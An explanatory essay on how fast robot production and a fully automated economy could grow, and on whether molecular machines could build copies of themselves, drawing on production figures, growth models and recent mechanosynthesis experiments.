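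UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou, in southern China, in September 2026 with a stated capacity of more than 10,000 humanoids a year, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH lance une usine de 10 000 robots humanoïdes* (2026). The company designed the line to finish a robot every ten minutes, so 10,000 would take about 1,670 hours, less than a year of single shifts. Robots do some of the work, including tightening the 2,000 or more screws in each new robot. But capacity is what a factory could make with enough parts and customers, and UBTECH hasn't announced any firm orders or delivery dates.

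Tesla has by far the largest target. Musk wants to make 20,000 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). That rate would be 1.04 million a year (iProfesional, *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana*). According to Teslarati, Musk says most of the equipment for making a million a year is already at the Fremont factory, but he expects output to rise slowly at first.

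Nobody outside Tesla knows how many Optimus robots it makes now. The entry for Optimus capacity in its quarterly report is blank, according to 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. Earlier in 2026, Tesla was aiming to make about 1,000 a week by the end of the year, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Tesla lance la production du robot Optimus* (2026). If it reached that rate, output would still have to double every 12 weeks throughout 2027 to reach 20,000 a week.

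| Company | Shipped | Capacity | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 5,100 in 2025; 8,400 in the first half of 2026 | – | – |
| Unitree | 5,900 in the first half of 2026 | – | – |
| UBTECH | – | Over 10,000 a year at Liuzhou | – |
| Tesla | A few hundred in 2025 | 1 million a year planned at Fremont | 20,000 a week by the end of 2027 |

### How fast people could expand production

Denain and Rivière imagine a "demand shock" at the end of 2027, when robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, and estimate how many robots people could be making three years later. Billions of people do such work, so demand for robots would be almost unlimited and money to build them would be easy to find.

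One estimate of how fast robot production could grow draws on wartime manufacturing. US fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year afterwards, so the yearly multiplier became about 2.2 times as large. For Soviet tanks, it became about 1.4 times as large. If humanoid robot production started at around 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 and its growth received a similar boost, it would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

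These comparisons could mislead in either direction. Robots that replaced manual workers might be worth far more than any wartime product, but a government at war can order whole industries to change what they make. Building an industry almost from scratch can also be slow. The United States took four years to create a synthetic rubber industry, even with wartime urgency and huge government spending.

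Denain and Rivière therefore also look at how much factories and suppliers could produce. A new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China if everything went well, and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting a car plant there might take only six to ten months. To make 10 million humanoids a year, companies would need about 110 million square feet of factory space, equal to 20 of Tesla's Texas plants. Based on UBTECH's stated capacity, they would need about a third more space. Building and running the factories would take perhaps 80,000 to 160,000 people, which is not many for such a valuable industry.

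Reducers, the gearboxes in robot joints, are harder to get. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and Denain and Rivière's reference robot uses six, so there are enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else buys any. The supply of cycloidal reducers, another type, sets the same limit. Tesla alone aims to make a million humanoids a year.

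Better hands would make the shortage of reducers worse. Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies built similar hands, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers. Robots with simple grippers would be much easier to produce in large numbers, but they might not be able to do all the work.

Reducers are still far easier to make than chips. Their makers work to tolerances of micrometres instead of nanometres and don't need cleanrooms. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030 even without a demand shock. With a demand shock, they think it could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

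Overall, they think people could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making more than 15 million a year would require unusually good luck and probably robots with simple hands.

That range is based on a demand shock at the end of 2027. If robots became good enough four years after that, the range would also shift about four years later, though companies would probably start with larger factories. On the other hand, Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run everything, and leave out the help that capable robots could give in building factories and making parts.

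Their analysis suggests that Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years from a complete prototype to 100 million robots is a little slow. If production reached 5 to 10 million robots a year after three years and then doubled annually, it would pass 100 million a year after about seven years. But Lee's estimate includes the time needed to make robots cheap and easy to repair, and a demand shock on this scale would happen only if robots were already cheap and easy to repair.

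### Growth without human labour

If machines did all the work, they would have to produce the steel, electricity and factories needed for more robots, as well as the robots themselves. An estimate of growth would have to cover all of these. Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast the whole system could grow. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and according to Binder he was right to within a couple of percentage points.

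The idea is easiest to see in an imaginary economy that makes only one product, machinery, and also uses machinery as its raw material. Its growth depends on three numbers:

- a, the share of output that production uses up as inputs;
- k, the value of the capital (factories and equipment) needed for each unit of yearly output;
- δ, the share of capital that wears out each year.

If yearly output is Y, the capital is K = kY. Production uses up aY, which leaves (1 − a)Y, and δK of that has to replace worn-out capital. If nobody consumes anything, the rest becomes new capital:

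yearly increase in K = (1 − a)Y − δK

Dividing both sides by K, and using Y/K = 1/k, gives the growth rate:

g = (1 − a)/k − δ

Suppose factories worth $50 million make $100 million of machinery each year, use up $60 million of it as inputs, and lose a tenth of their own value to wear. Of the remaining $40 million of machinery, $5 million replaces worn-out equipment and $35 million is new capital. So a = 0.6, k = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, and g = 0.4/0.5 − 0.1 = 0.7 a year. If new capital starts producing immediately, the doubling time is ln 2/g = 0.693/0.7, or about one year. If the same output needed twice as much capital, g would fall to 0.3 and doubling would take 2.3 years.

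Real economies grow far more slowly, mainly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Investing much more would also make little sense, since the extra factories would have no workers. If machines could make the workers too, people would no longer have that reason to limit investment.

Binder's full model has 398 industries, to which he adds one that makes robots and one that sells computing. Each of the three numbers becomes a table, and the equation becomes

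x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of each industry. Ax is what the industries use up as inputs, Dx is what they need to replace worn-out capital, and gBx is the new capital they need to grow at rate g. Von Neumann worked out the mathematics for finding the mix of industries that can grow fastest while staying in proportion.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a central growth rate of 0.788 a year, at which the economy would double in about 10.5 months. Construction would rise from 4.7% of output today to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, while robot manufacturing would be only 1.4%. Binder's $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks, but the economy would take much longer to double because most of the time goes into reproducing the buildings, machine tools and metalworks that robots need.

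### What would slow it down

The central rate assumes that plants run day and night, as in a wartime emergency, with pauses for maintenance. At the hours American plants work now, the rate would be 0.56, and doubling would take 15 months. The table shows how other changes affect the round-the-clock rate.

| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
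| Robots and computing cost nothing | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots cost ten times as much, and AI needs ten times as much computing | 0.46 | 18 months |
| Average delays of six months for buildings and five weeks for equipment | 0.66 | 13 months |
| Average delays of two years for buildings and six months for equipment | 0.46 | 18 months |
| All energy from nuclear power | 0.50 | 17 months |
| All energy from solar power, with four-hour batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |

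A tenfold rise in costs would bring the price of a robot to $300,000, which isn't far above what Binder says humanoids cost now. Even then, the economy would double in a year and a half.

Delays matter because the machines that start work today come from an economy that was smaller when it produced them. In a simplified version of the model that leaves out wear, an economy that would grow at rate r without delays grows at a lower rate g when new capital takes τ years to start working:

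g = r × e^(−gτ)

With r = 0.7 and a six-month delay, g is about 0.54, and doubling takes over 15 months instead of 12. Doubling r to 1.4 raises g only to about 0.9. So the faster an economy could otherwise grow, the more the delay slows it. Binder notes that the average delay is about half the construction time, because builders install materials gradually. A six-month delay therefore corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build, which is realistic for many factories today.

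Energy is a more serious problem than metals. Falling ore quality would reduce the rate by only about 0.02 a year, but building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil. Coal would last much longer but would severely damage the climate. Binder's solar case may be optimistic, because a four-hour battery wouldn't last through the night, and factories that run around the clock would need more storage or another source of power.

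Binder's summary combines several of these effects. Costlier mining and fuel, together with average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, lower the rate to 0.59. If people also consumed part of the output, the rate might fall to 0.32, a doubling every 26 months. But the summary represents the move away from fossil fuels by doubling the capital that mining needs, which is much less costly than his own solar case. If delays and consumption reduced the solar rate in the same proportions, it would fall to about 0.2, and the economy would double every three to four years.

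The maximum could also be higher, because the central case uses American production methods from 2017. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks how machines would produce things if labour were almost free and capital were scarce. They wouldn't need offices or drivers' cabs. They could build cheap equipment that wears out quickly, since a machine designed to last 30 years is wasteful in an economy that doubles every year. They might go back to older methods, because a steel mill from 1947 used more workers but less machinery per tonne. Binder estimates that such changes would cut the doubling time to four to eight months. He is most confident about removing offices and other things that exist only for human workers, and much less sure about the rest.

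The economy could not start growing at any of these rates, because it now makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double, then only two to double again. During that first doubling, investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, physical goods would become more expensive, and factories might well hire more people.

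All these rates assume that machines already do every job and that their owners invest in the right things. They are maximum rates, so they can't be used to predict when a robot workforce will reach a given size, or whether anyone will build one.

### Two shorter calculations

In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two simpler ways. In both, they assume that plenty of AI systems can control robots as well as people control their bodies, but that physical technology is no better than today's.

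The note's first calculation compares the value of America's factories with what they produce in a year. It gives US manufacturing's value added in 2022 as $2.6 billion and its physical capital as $5.4 billion, but both figures should be in trillions. Opportimes (2026) gives the Commerce Department's figure for value added as $2,650 billion, and FRED's *Real Value Added by Industry* (2026) gives $2,281 billion in 2017 prices. The mistake doesn't affect the ratio of capital to yearly value added, which is 5.4/2.6, or about 2.1 years.

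This is a cruder version of Binder's one-product formula. It leaves out compounding, which would shorten the doubling time to about 1.4 years, and wear, which would bring it back up to about 1.8 years if a tenth of the capital wore out each year. It also leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories. Davidson and Hadshar think very capable AI management could make the capital two to four times as productive, so they reduce the doubling time from two years to one or less.

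Their second calculation is how long a humanoid robot would take to earn the cost of building another. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. They assume a robot would work three times as many hours, by running day and night, and be twice as productive per hour as the average worker, so it would earn $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in 100,000/240,000 of a year, or five months.

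The note's summary table inverts both formulas for doubling time. The first should be capital divided by yearly value added, and the second should be the robot's cost divided by its yearly earnings. Davidson and Hadshar do the arithmetic correctly elsewhere in the note, so their conclusions don't change.

Davidson and Hadshar think five months is too short a doubling time. The price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the maker expects to use the factory for years. If the number of robots had to double within months, the maker would need new factories almost immediately. Davidson and Hadshar think this would raise the doubling time to one or two years, and that cheap AI engineers and managers might bring it back down to about one. The earnings in the estimate are also doubtful, because once robots were common, they would compete with each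 other for work and couldn't all earn the wages that people earn now.

The agreement between Forethought and Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods aren't independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting the factory calculation. They also give less weight to the robot calculation. Their main text puts the doubling time "on the order of a year", but their appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years".

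### Falling costs

Growth could speed up if machines became cheaper to make. An experience curve describes how the cost of a product falls each time the total number ever made doubles. Davidson and Hadshar report that halving costs took 2 to 10 doublings for energy technologies and about 3 for the economy as a whole. The investment firm ARK Invest gives a figure of 1 doubling for robots but doesn't provide its data.

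If it takes d doublings to halve the cost of robots and other machines, each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−1/d). Davidson and Hadshar assume that halving this cost would double the machines' growth rate, so each doubling also multiplies the doubling time by 2^(−1/d). The table shows the results if the first doubling takes a year.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling | Time for ten doublings |
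|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 years |
| 3 | 21% | 4.4 years |
| 5 | 13% | 5.8 years |
| Costs never fall | 0% | 10 years |

Davidson and Hadshar expect one to five doublings before the growth rate doubles. This is probably too fast for the machine economy as a whole, at least early on. Companies have made so few humanoids that the total can double many times in a few years. Doubling the total amount of steel, concrete or generators ever made would take much longer, because people have been making them for over a century. Cheaper robots alone would hardly help, because in Binder's model even free robots and computing would raise the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.85. Buildings, machinery and power need to get cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that if the costs of one kind of capital fell more slowly, it could hold everything else back.

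Experience curves also come from industries in which people did research while production grew, so costs fell partly because of new ideas and not just because factories had made more units. Costs might fall faster than these curves imply if AI did the research much faster, or more slowly if production grew so fast that nobody had time to learn from one generation of factories before starting the next.

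### Why many economists expect much less

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 1% to American GDP over ten years. Binder objects that such an estimate holds AI roughly at its 2023 capabilities. The objection is fair if someone uses the estimate to dismiss explosive growth, but both could be right, because Acemoglu was estimating the effect of automating some tasks, while Binder calculates what would be possible if machines did all of them. Binder acknowledges that predicting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen, and says that this "may be right".

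The economists Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of the growth in productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. The tasks that machines didn't do would have been "weak links" that held back the rest. This is good evidence against expecting explosive growth from AI that is very good at office work but can't do much else. Binder's calculation assumes there are no weak links left, so this evidence doesn't count against it, but it does show how much the result depends on that assumption.

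Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) takes a position between the two. It calls growth explosive if world output in one year is at least 30% higher than in any earlier year, and considers objections such as regulation and bottlenecks in production. Erdil and Besiroglu find explosive growth plausible but think high confidence in it is unwarranted, partly because the prediction applies economic models to conditions in which nobody has tested them.

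Binder's results fall on both sides of the 30% line. His rate of 0.32, after delays and consumption, equals about 38% a year. The slower solar economy, at 0.2, would grow by a little over 20%. The comparison is rough because Binder measures physical output, not GDP. If machines made goods extremely cheap while people still paid other people for childcare or live music, these services could make up most of GDP, which would then grow much more slowly than the number of factories.

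Economic theory doesn't rule out growth as fast as Binder's. *Economic growth under transformative AI*, by Trammell and Korinek, surveys models in which AI lowers the growth rate, raises it permanently, makes it accelerate for ever, or produces infinite output in a finite time. Binder's constant rate fits the second type. Forethought's experience curves, taken literally, imply infinite output in a finite time. If it takes three doublings to halve costs, any number of doublings would fit into less than five years. That can't happen, so the curves must stop applying at some point, but nobody knows where.

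In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can copy themselves, would raise growth dramatically in a wide range of models, while automating research alone might not. This supports Binder's claim that an economy could grow very fast without new science, but it also makes physical automation essential. Even if AI systems did all the world's research, they might not produce an industrial explosion if mines and factories still needed people.

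Self-sufficient AI doesn't require explosive growth either, because Cotra's test has no minimum speed at which machines must multiply. In the one-product example, growth stays above zero until the machines need eight times as much capital to produce the same output. So robots could be slow, expensive and badly organised and still sustain themselves, as long as they could do every essential job before their inherited equipment wore out.

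## Whether molecular machines can build copies of themselves

Living cells show that molecular machinery can copy itself. No one yet knows whether a molecular machine could build whatever its designers chose, atom by atom, including another machine like itself. People have argued about this since the 1980s, mostly on theoretical grounds. Since 2025 a few experiments have begun to test it directly.

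### Smalley's fingers

The best-known critic of the idea was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. Freitas and Merkle quote his 2001 claim that self-replicating mechanical nanobots are "simply not possible in our world". He had two reasons:

- Fat fingers: a reaction depends on all the atoms around the new bond, so a machine would need many fingers to control them. The fingers would also consist of atoms, and they wouldn't all fit into a space about a nanometre wide.
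- Sticky fingers: a finger that bonds to an atom firmly enough to carry it may not let go in the right place.

Smalley concluded that putting every atom in its place would take "magic fingers", a phrase that appears in The Kurzweil Library's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly*. Freitas and Merkle point out that both of his objections are to mechanosynthesis, not self-replication. They are right, but a nanofactory couldn't copy itself without mechanosynthesis.

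Drexler replied in an open letter posted online by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation he co-founded. He wrote that, like enzymes and ribosomes, his assemblers "neither have nor need" such fingers. An enzyme holds two reactive molecules in the right position so that they bond, without gripping atoms one by one.

In December 2003 the chemistry magazine C&EN published an exchange between Drexler and Smalley, in which Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes. *Grey goo is unlikely* quotes his argument that controlling a reaction takes a large, intricately shaped group of atoms, "something very much like an enzyme". But enzymes work in water, he said, and living things can't make steel or silicon crystals. He argued that a machine with enzymes inside it could therefore make only the kinds of things biology makes, and that Drexler hadn't explained what would replace enzymes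 in a machine that worked without water.

Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes or cells, and that chemists carry out many reactions without water. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together doesn't make them react in the intended way, any more than pushing a boy and a girl together makes them fall in love.

Smalley's point about water was his weakest. According to Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote in June 2004 that he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled chemistry needs water. Chemists had also known since the 1980s that some enzymes keep working in almost dry solvents. But Drexler's comparison with ribosomes proved less than he needed. Ribosomes show that positioning molecules is enough for one family of reactions, with the help of a catalyst that evolution refined over billions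 of years, but not that a stiff, dry tool could do the same for diamond. There was already some evidence that a tool could release a molecule it was holding. Lee and Ho (1999), in *Single-Bond Formation and Characterization with a Scanning Tunneling Microscope*, had used a microscope tip to pick up single carbon monoxide molecules and bond them, through the carbon, to a chosen iron atom. But attaching ready-made molecules to an atom on a metal surface is much simpler than building a solid object.

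### Heat, friction and shifting surfaces

Richard Jones, a physicist who studies soft materials, raised objections that are harder to answer because they apply to whole machines, not just single reactions. *The future of nanotechnology* (Jones, 2004) notes that Drexler expected engineers with better materials to outdo evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same. Jones thinks softness is an advantage in warm water, where molecules constantly hit everything. Cells use these collisions to move materials around, while a rigid machine has to withstand them.

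In December 2005 Jones (2005), in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, listed the problems he wanted Drexler's supporters to work on:

- Surfaces. A gear a few nanometres wide is mostly surface, and atoms at a bare surface tend to move into new arrangements. Some small diamond clusters end up with a coating like graphite.
- Heat. Drexler had calculated that heat would move the tip of a molecular arm by less than the width of an atom. Jones accepts this, but says that the arm's mounting would wobble too, and that nobody had simulated a complicated machine with all its parts moving.
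- Friction. Where Jones could compare the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* with detailed simulations, the estimates were much too low. Machines with so much internal surface might overheat.
- The motor. Drexler's electric motor existed only in outline, and it seemed to need very precise spacing between parts that heat would shake.
- Intake. A nanofactory would have to let in its raw materials while keeping out water and oxygen almost perfectly. The pumps in cell membranes are selective, but not nearly that selective.
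- The route. Jones couldn't see how engineers would get from wet, protein-based machines to dry, diamond-like ones, because the two need incompatible conditions.

Drexler's side had answers to some of these objections. Freitas and Merkle note that Feynman suggested running tiny bearings dry in 1959, and that Drexler analysed in 1987 how a bearing's symmetry affects how it slides. In *Drexler responds*, Jones reports Drexler's arguments that atomically smooth diamond surfaces should have very little friction, and that biology has never explored machines that work without water, so we can learn little from its designs about how well such machines could perform.

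Jones replied that a design can be the best only for a particular environment, and that he wouldn't rule out Drexler's machines working at 3 kelvin (about −270 °C) in a very good vacuum. This is a large concession, because AI systems could run refrigerators and vacuum pumps, so machines that worked only under those conditions might still be useful to them. But such machines couldn't be the solar-powered specks that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, which would build themselves out of ordinary air.

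Jones also wrote under his post that a 15-year timeline for the technology was "simply not credible". More than 20 years have passed, and he was right. In a later interview in Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, he still thought that shrinking mechanical engineering to atomic size would be much harder than many of Drexler's followers believed.

The US National Academies considered the same question at the request of Congress. Their 2006 report, *A Matter of Size*, accepted that people could calculate how such a manufacturing system might perform. But it found that nobody could reliably predict which reactions the system could carry out, how fast it would run, how many errors it would make or how efficiently it would use energy. It recommended funding experiments to test the models. Some of these figures are now available, but only for the simplest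 steps.

### Moving atoms and bonding them

A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp tip less than a nanometre above a surface and measures the tiny current that crosses the gap. Since 1990 researchers have also used such tips to push atoms around, and have automated some of this work. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026) reviews two decades of research at the University of Nottingham and mentions another group's atomic memory that took many thousands of automated steps.

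*Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI-guided tip that arranged 37 carbon monoxide molecules on copper. The molecules were already scattered over the surface, and the system chose one for each target and dragged it there. When the tip changed shape and began to move molecules the wrong way, a person had to restore it. According to *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025), the fundamental problem with this kind of work is that fabrication is slow and requires expert operators.

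Molecules that slide over a metal surface are only loosely attached to it. To build something solid, a tip has to leave atoms behind in strong bonds, which is much harder. The Nottingham group once dropped five single copper atoms in succession, but Alonso Perez and colleagues say this was an exception for the group, whose tip usually dropped a clump of atoms soon after a single one. Other groups have consistently transferred single atoms hundreds of times. By placing atoms from above, the Nottingham group built a compact triangle of three copper atoms, which they couldn't make by pushing atoms sideways.

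The main difficulty is that nobody normally knows exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, and every contact with the surface may rearrange them.

### Tools made of single molecules

CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company whose research team includes Freitas and Merkle, found a way round this problem. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that swaps the roles of the tip and the surface. The probe ends in a broad, flat crystal of silicon, and the sharp points are identical molecules standing on the surface below. Each molecule can both image the probe's flat end and react with it. Because chemists design the molecules, the team knows what is at the sharp end.

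The molecule is a small cage of atoms on three legs, with a pair of carbon atoms at the top under a cap of iodine. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, use it to build on the probe as follows:

1. Pulses of voltage remove two hydrogen atoms from the probe's surface, which leaves two reactive spots.
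2. A higher voltage knocks the iodine cap off the molecule, away from the building site.
3. The team sets the voltage to zero and moves the probe towards the molecule, going 0.05 nanometres deeper at each attempt, until a carbon atom bonds to the silicon.
4. The probe pulls back. The bond between the carbon pair and the germanium atom in the cage breaks, and the pair stays on the probe.
5. The probe moves to a fresh molecule, which takes an image of the result and can add the next pair.

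Barrera and colleagues had removed single hydrogen atoms in 27 of 28 trials. In May 2026 Cowie and colleagues reported adding carbon:

| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Lengthen one pair into a chain of four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Lengthen the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

At these rates, the whole sequence would succeed about 70% of the time. The largest pattern was an X of nine pairs of carbon atoms on a site a few nanometres across. The four-atom chains were the first structures in which the team bonded new carbon to carbon it had already placed.

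These experiments show that Smalley's sticky-fingers objection doesn't always hold. Whether the tool lets go depends on which bond breaks first, and designers can influence that. On bare silicon, the same molecule left its carbon pair behind only 54% of the time and sometimes pulled out a silicon atom instead. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) replaced the molecule's germanium atom with carbon and shortened its legs. The new tool never left its carbon behind and removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin.

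The fat-fingers objection has been tested less, because the tool approaches a flat, open surface where it has plenty of room. It might not have enough room to reach a corner inside a half-built gear.

The results also support the National Academies' caution about calculations. When the probe pulls back, either of two bonds can break. Their calculated strengths differ by only about 1%, and if anything the difference favours the wrong bond breaking. The team had to do the experiment to learn that the right bond nearly always breaks.

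Some evidence also supports Jones's worry about surfaces. When Blue and colleagues removed single silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the atoms left behind sometimes moved and formed a new pair. A single gap kept switching between shapes even at 4 kelvin. The carbon pairs, however, stayed in place for days to weeks. Designers may be able to choose stable structures, but they can't assume that atoms will stay where a tool puts them.

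All of these results come from the company itself, which identifies what it has built largely by comparing microscope images with simulations. Such images can be misread. According to the Nottingham review, several groups thought they could see hydrogen bonds in their images, until others showed that a flexible molecule on the tip could produce the same lines where there was no bond. Cowie and colleagues also rely on several other kinds of evidence, including changes in the tool after each reaction, so a similar mistake seems less likely, but an independent group should still repeat the work.

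People built the large amount of equipment that placed these 18 atoms. They supplied the silicon crystals, vacuum pumps, liquid helium and ready-made tool molecules. Each tool molecule delivers two carbon atoms and is then used up. This work is well short of Phase A on NASA's scale for self-replicating machines, because nothing the team has built can build anything else.

### How long a microgram would take

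In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues wrote the letters "Si" in 12 silicon atoms on a tin-covered surface by swapping atoms between the surface and the tip of an atomic force microscope. They placed about eight atoms an hour, taking an hour and a half in all. Alonso Perez and colleagues admire the control this took but say the method relies on a lucky combination of materials.

A microgram of silicon, roughly the mass of a tiny speck of dust, contains about 2.1 × 10¹⁶ atoms. At eight an hour, one probe would need

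2.1 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 8 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁵ hours,

which is about 300 billion years, or more than 20 times the age of the universe. To finish in a year, somebody would need 300 billion probes. If probes could build more probes, 39 doublings from a single one would be enough.

Those doublings are useful only if each one is quick. Drexler's molecular arm has about 4 million atoms. If a device had to place that many to copy itself, the copying time would depend on the same placement rate:

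| Atoms placed per hour | Time for one probe to build a microgram | Doublings needed to finish in a year | Time to copy a 4-million-atom arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (2008 experiment) | 300 billion years | 39 | 57 years |
| 8,000 | 300 million years | 29 | 3 weeks |
| 3.6 billion (a million a second, as in the designs) | 680 years | 10 | 4 seconds |

At eight atoms an hour, the doublings alone would take more than 2,000 years. Working a thousand times faster, at two or three atoms a second, would cut them to about 20 months, because each copy would take less time and fewer copies would be needed. The table understates the task, though, because an arm also needs a frame, a power supply and a controller, which would contain many more atoms.

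It also assumes that nothing goes wrong. At 97% per step, the best rate in the carbon experiments, a sequence of 100 steps would succeed only about one time in 20. Building an arm of 4 million atoms, two at a time, would take 2 million steps. For an even chance of completing them all without a mistake, the error rate could be no higher than about one in 3 million steps. Today's rate is between one in 6 and one in 36. As with larger robots, correcting mistakes would make the target easier to reach. Blue and colleagues have begun to do this by picking up loose silicon atoms from the surface.

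### Copies of DNA, and machines of protein

Other laboratories have had more success with replication itself, by starting from much more complicated parts.

DNA strands stick together only where their sequences match, so researchers can design strands that fold themselves into a chosen shape. In *Exponential growth and selection in self-replicating materials from DNA origami rafts*, He, Sha and colleagues (2017) made flat tiles this way and joined them in pairs. Each pair attracted two matching loose tiles from the liquid and held them side by side. Ultraviolet light then linked the new pair, and heat separated it from the old one. After 24 rounds there were more than 7 million copies, so the number nearly doubled each round.

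*Toward three-dimensional DNA industrial nanorobots* (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a device about 100 nanometres across. It folds to bring parts together at an angle, holds them while light welds them, and can copy its own three-dimensional structure.

This is exponential growth, which no scanning probe has come close to achieving. But people made all the strands and folded them into tiles beforehand, and controlled the heat and light. The systems resemble Cornell's self-copying stack of cubes more than a bacterium, because they copy an arrangement of supplied parts. A device made of DNA is also too soft and fragile to do most of what Drexler has in mind.

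Proteins are more versatile, and AI has made designing them much easier. *Computational design of mechanically coupled axle-rotor protein assemblies* (Courbet et al., 2022) describes designed proteins that join into an axle inside a ring. Random thermal motion moves the axle between different positions in the ring, but nothing drives it in one direction. *Computational design of serine hydrolases* (Lauko et al., 2025) describes enzymes designed from scratch that catalyse a multi-step reaction, which is closer to the controlled chemistry that Smalley said a machine would need. Living bacteria made the proteins in both studies, and none of these designs can make another protein, let alone a ribosome.

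### Cells with fewer genes, and clusters of frog cells

A cell that biologists understood completely would be a better starting point for designed machinery. In 2016 Hutchison and colleagues at the J. Craig Venter Institute published *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome*, which describes a bacterium that has only 473 genes and doubles in about three hours. The team didn't know what 149 of those genes did. They designed the genome on a computer and had it made chemically, but they put it into an existing cell, which supplied the first ribosomes, membrane and everything else. The bacterium also needs a rich broth of ready-made nutrients.

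Other groups are trying to build a cell from purified parts. *A partially self-regenerating synthetic cell* (Lavickova et al., 2020) describes a mixture that kept replacing some of its own proteins for many hours, while people supplied its ribosomes and a steady flow of fresh ingredients. The share of its own parts that such a mixture can make is a measure of closure at the molecular scale. Ribosomes are the hard part to make, because they are the largest machine in the system and it needs them to make any protein.

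*Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2021) describes clusters of about 3,000 frog cells that swim by beating tiny hairs. In a dish of loose frog cells, the clusters pushed the loose cells into piles, and the larger piles grew into new swimming clusters. Round clusters replicated for at most two generations. An AI search found that C-shaped clusters gathered cells better, and their descendants continued replicating for up to four generations.

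No known organism reproduces like this, and the process closely resembles von Neumann's machine in its sea of spare parts. But the spare parts here were living frog cells, each far more complicated than anything people can build, and the clusters only gathered them. The experiment is evidence that a very simple behaviour can be enough for replication when the parts do nearly everything themselves, but it provides almost no evidence about how to make the parts.

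### A review from 2023 and the replies to it

titotal (2023), in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, investigated the kind of diamond-like machine that Yudkowsky has warned about. The writer is a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations, and questioned Philip Moriarty, who leads the Nottingham work, about the experiments. The review found a small field that had largely stalled, without a basic demonstration of building in diamond. titotal thought it unlikely that even an AGI could develop the technology quickly.

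One critic replied that the evidence "basically doesn't relate to resolving the disagreement", because the disagreement was about what a superintelligence could do, not what a few underfunded people had done. In the comments on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal answered that the review examined one proposed method and was never meant to debunk AI risk as a whole. The state of the technology, its technical obstacles and the likely help from machine learning were, in titotal's view, all relevant to whether that method would work.

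The slow progress doesn't show that the technology is impossible, since hardly anybody was working on it. But the obstacles described in the review are physical, such as tips that change without warning, and any inventor would have to deal with them.

The review's description of the field is now out of date. CBN has since placed carbon mechanically and bonded more carbon to it, with government funding. The work used 18 atoms, on silicon rather than diamond, so the field shouldn't be called dead, but there is not yet reason to expect nanofactories soon. Moriarty's own group now asks whether AI could choose the right tip for each job, correct mistakes and eventually assemble things large enough to see. Alonso Perez and colleagues say that anything even remotely like Drexler's vision would need a whole system of automatic decisions, from recognising what is in the image to choosing the next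 step.

### What is missing, in order

A machine that copied itself by mechanosynthesis would probably have to come last in a sequence like this one. Each step includes a result that would show somebody had achieved it.

1. Reliable placement without people. An automated probe builds a planned structure of about a thousand atoms, finds and corrects its own mistakes, and an independent laboratory confirms the result.
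2. Solid objects. A probe builds a block many layers thick, such as a small piece of diamond, and reaches into gaps as well as open surfaces. This would be the proper test of Smalley's fat fingers.
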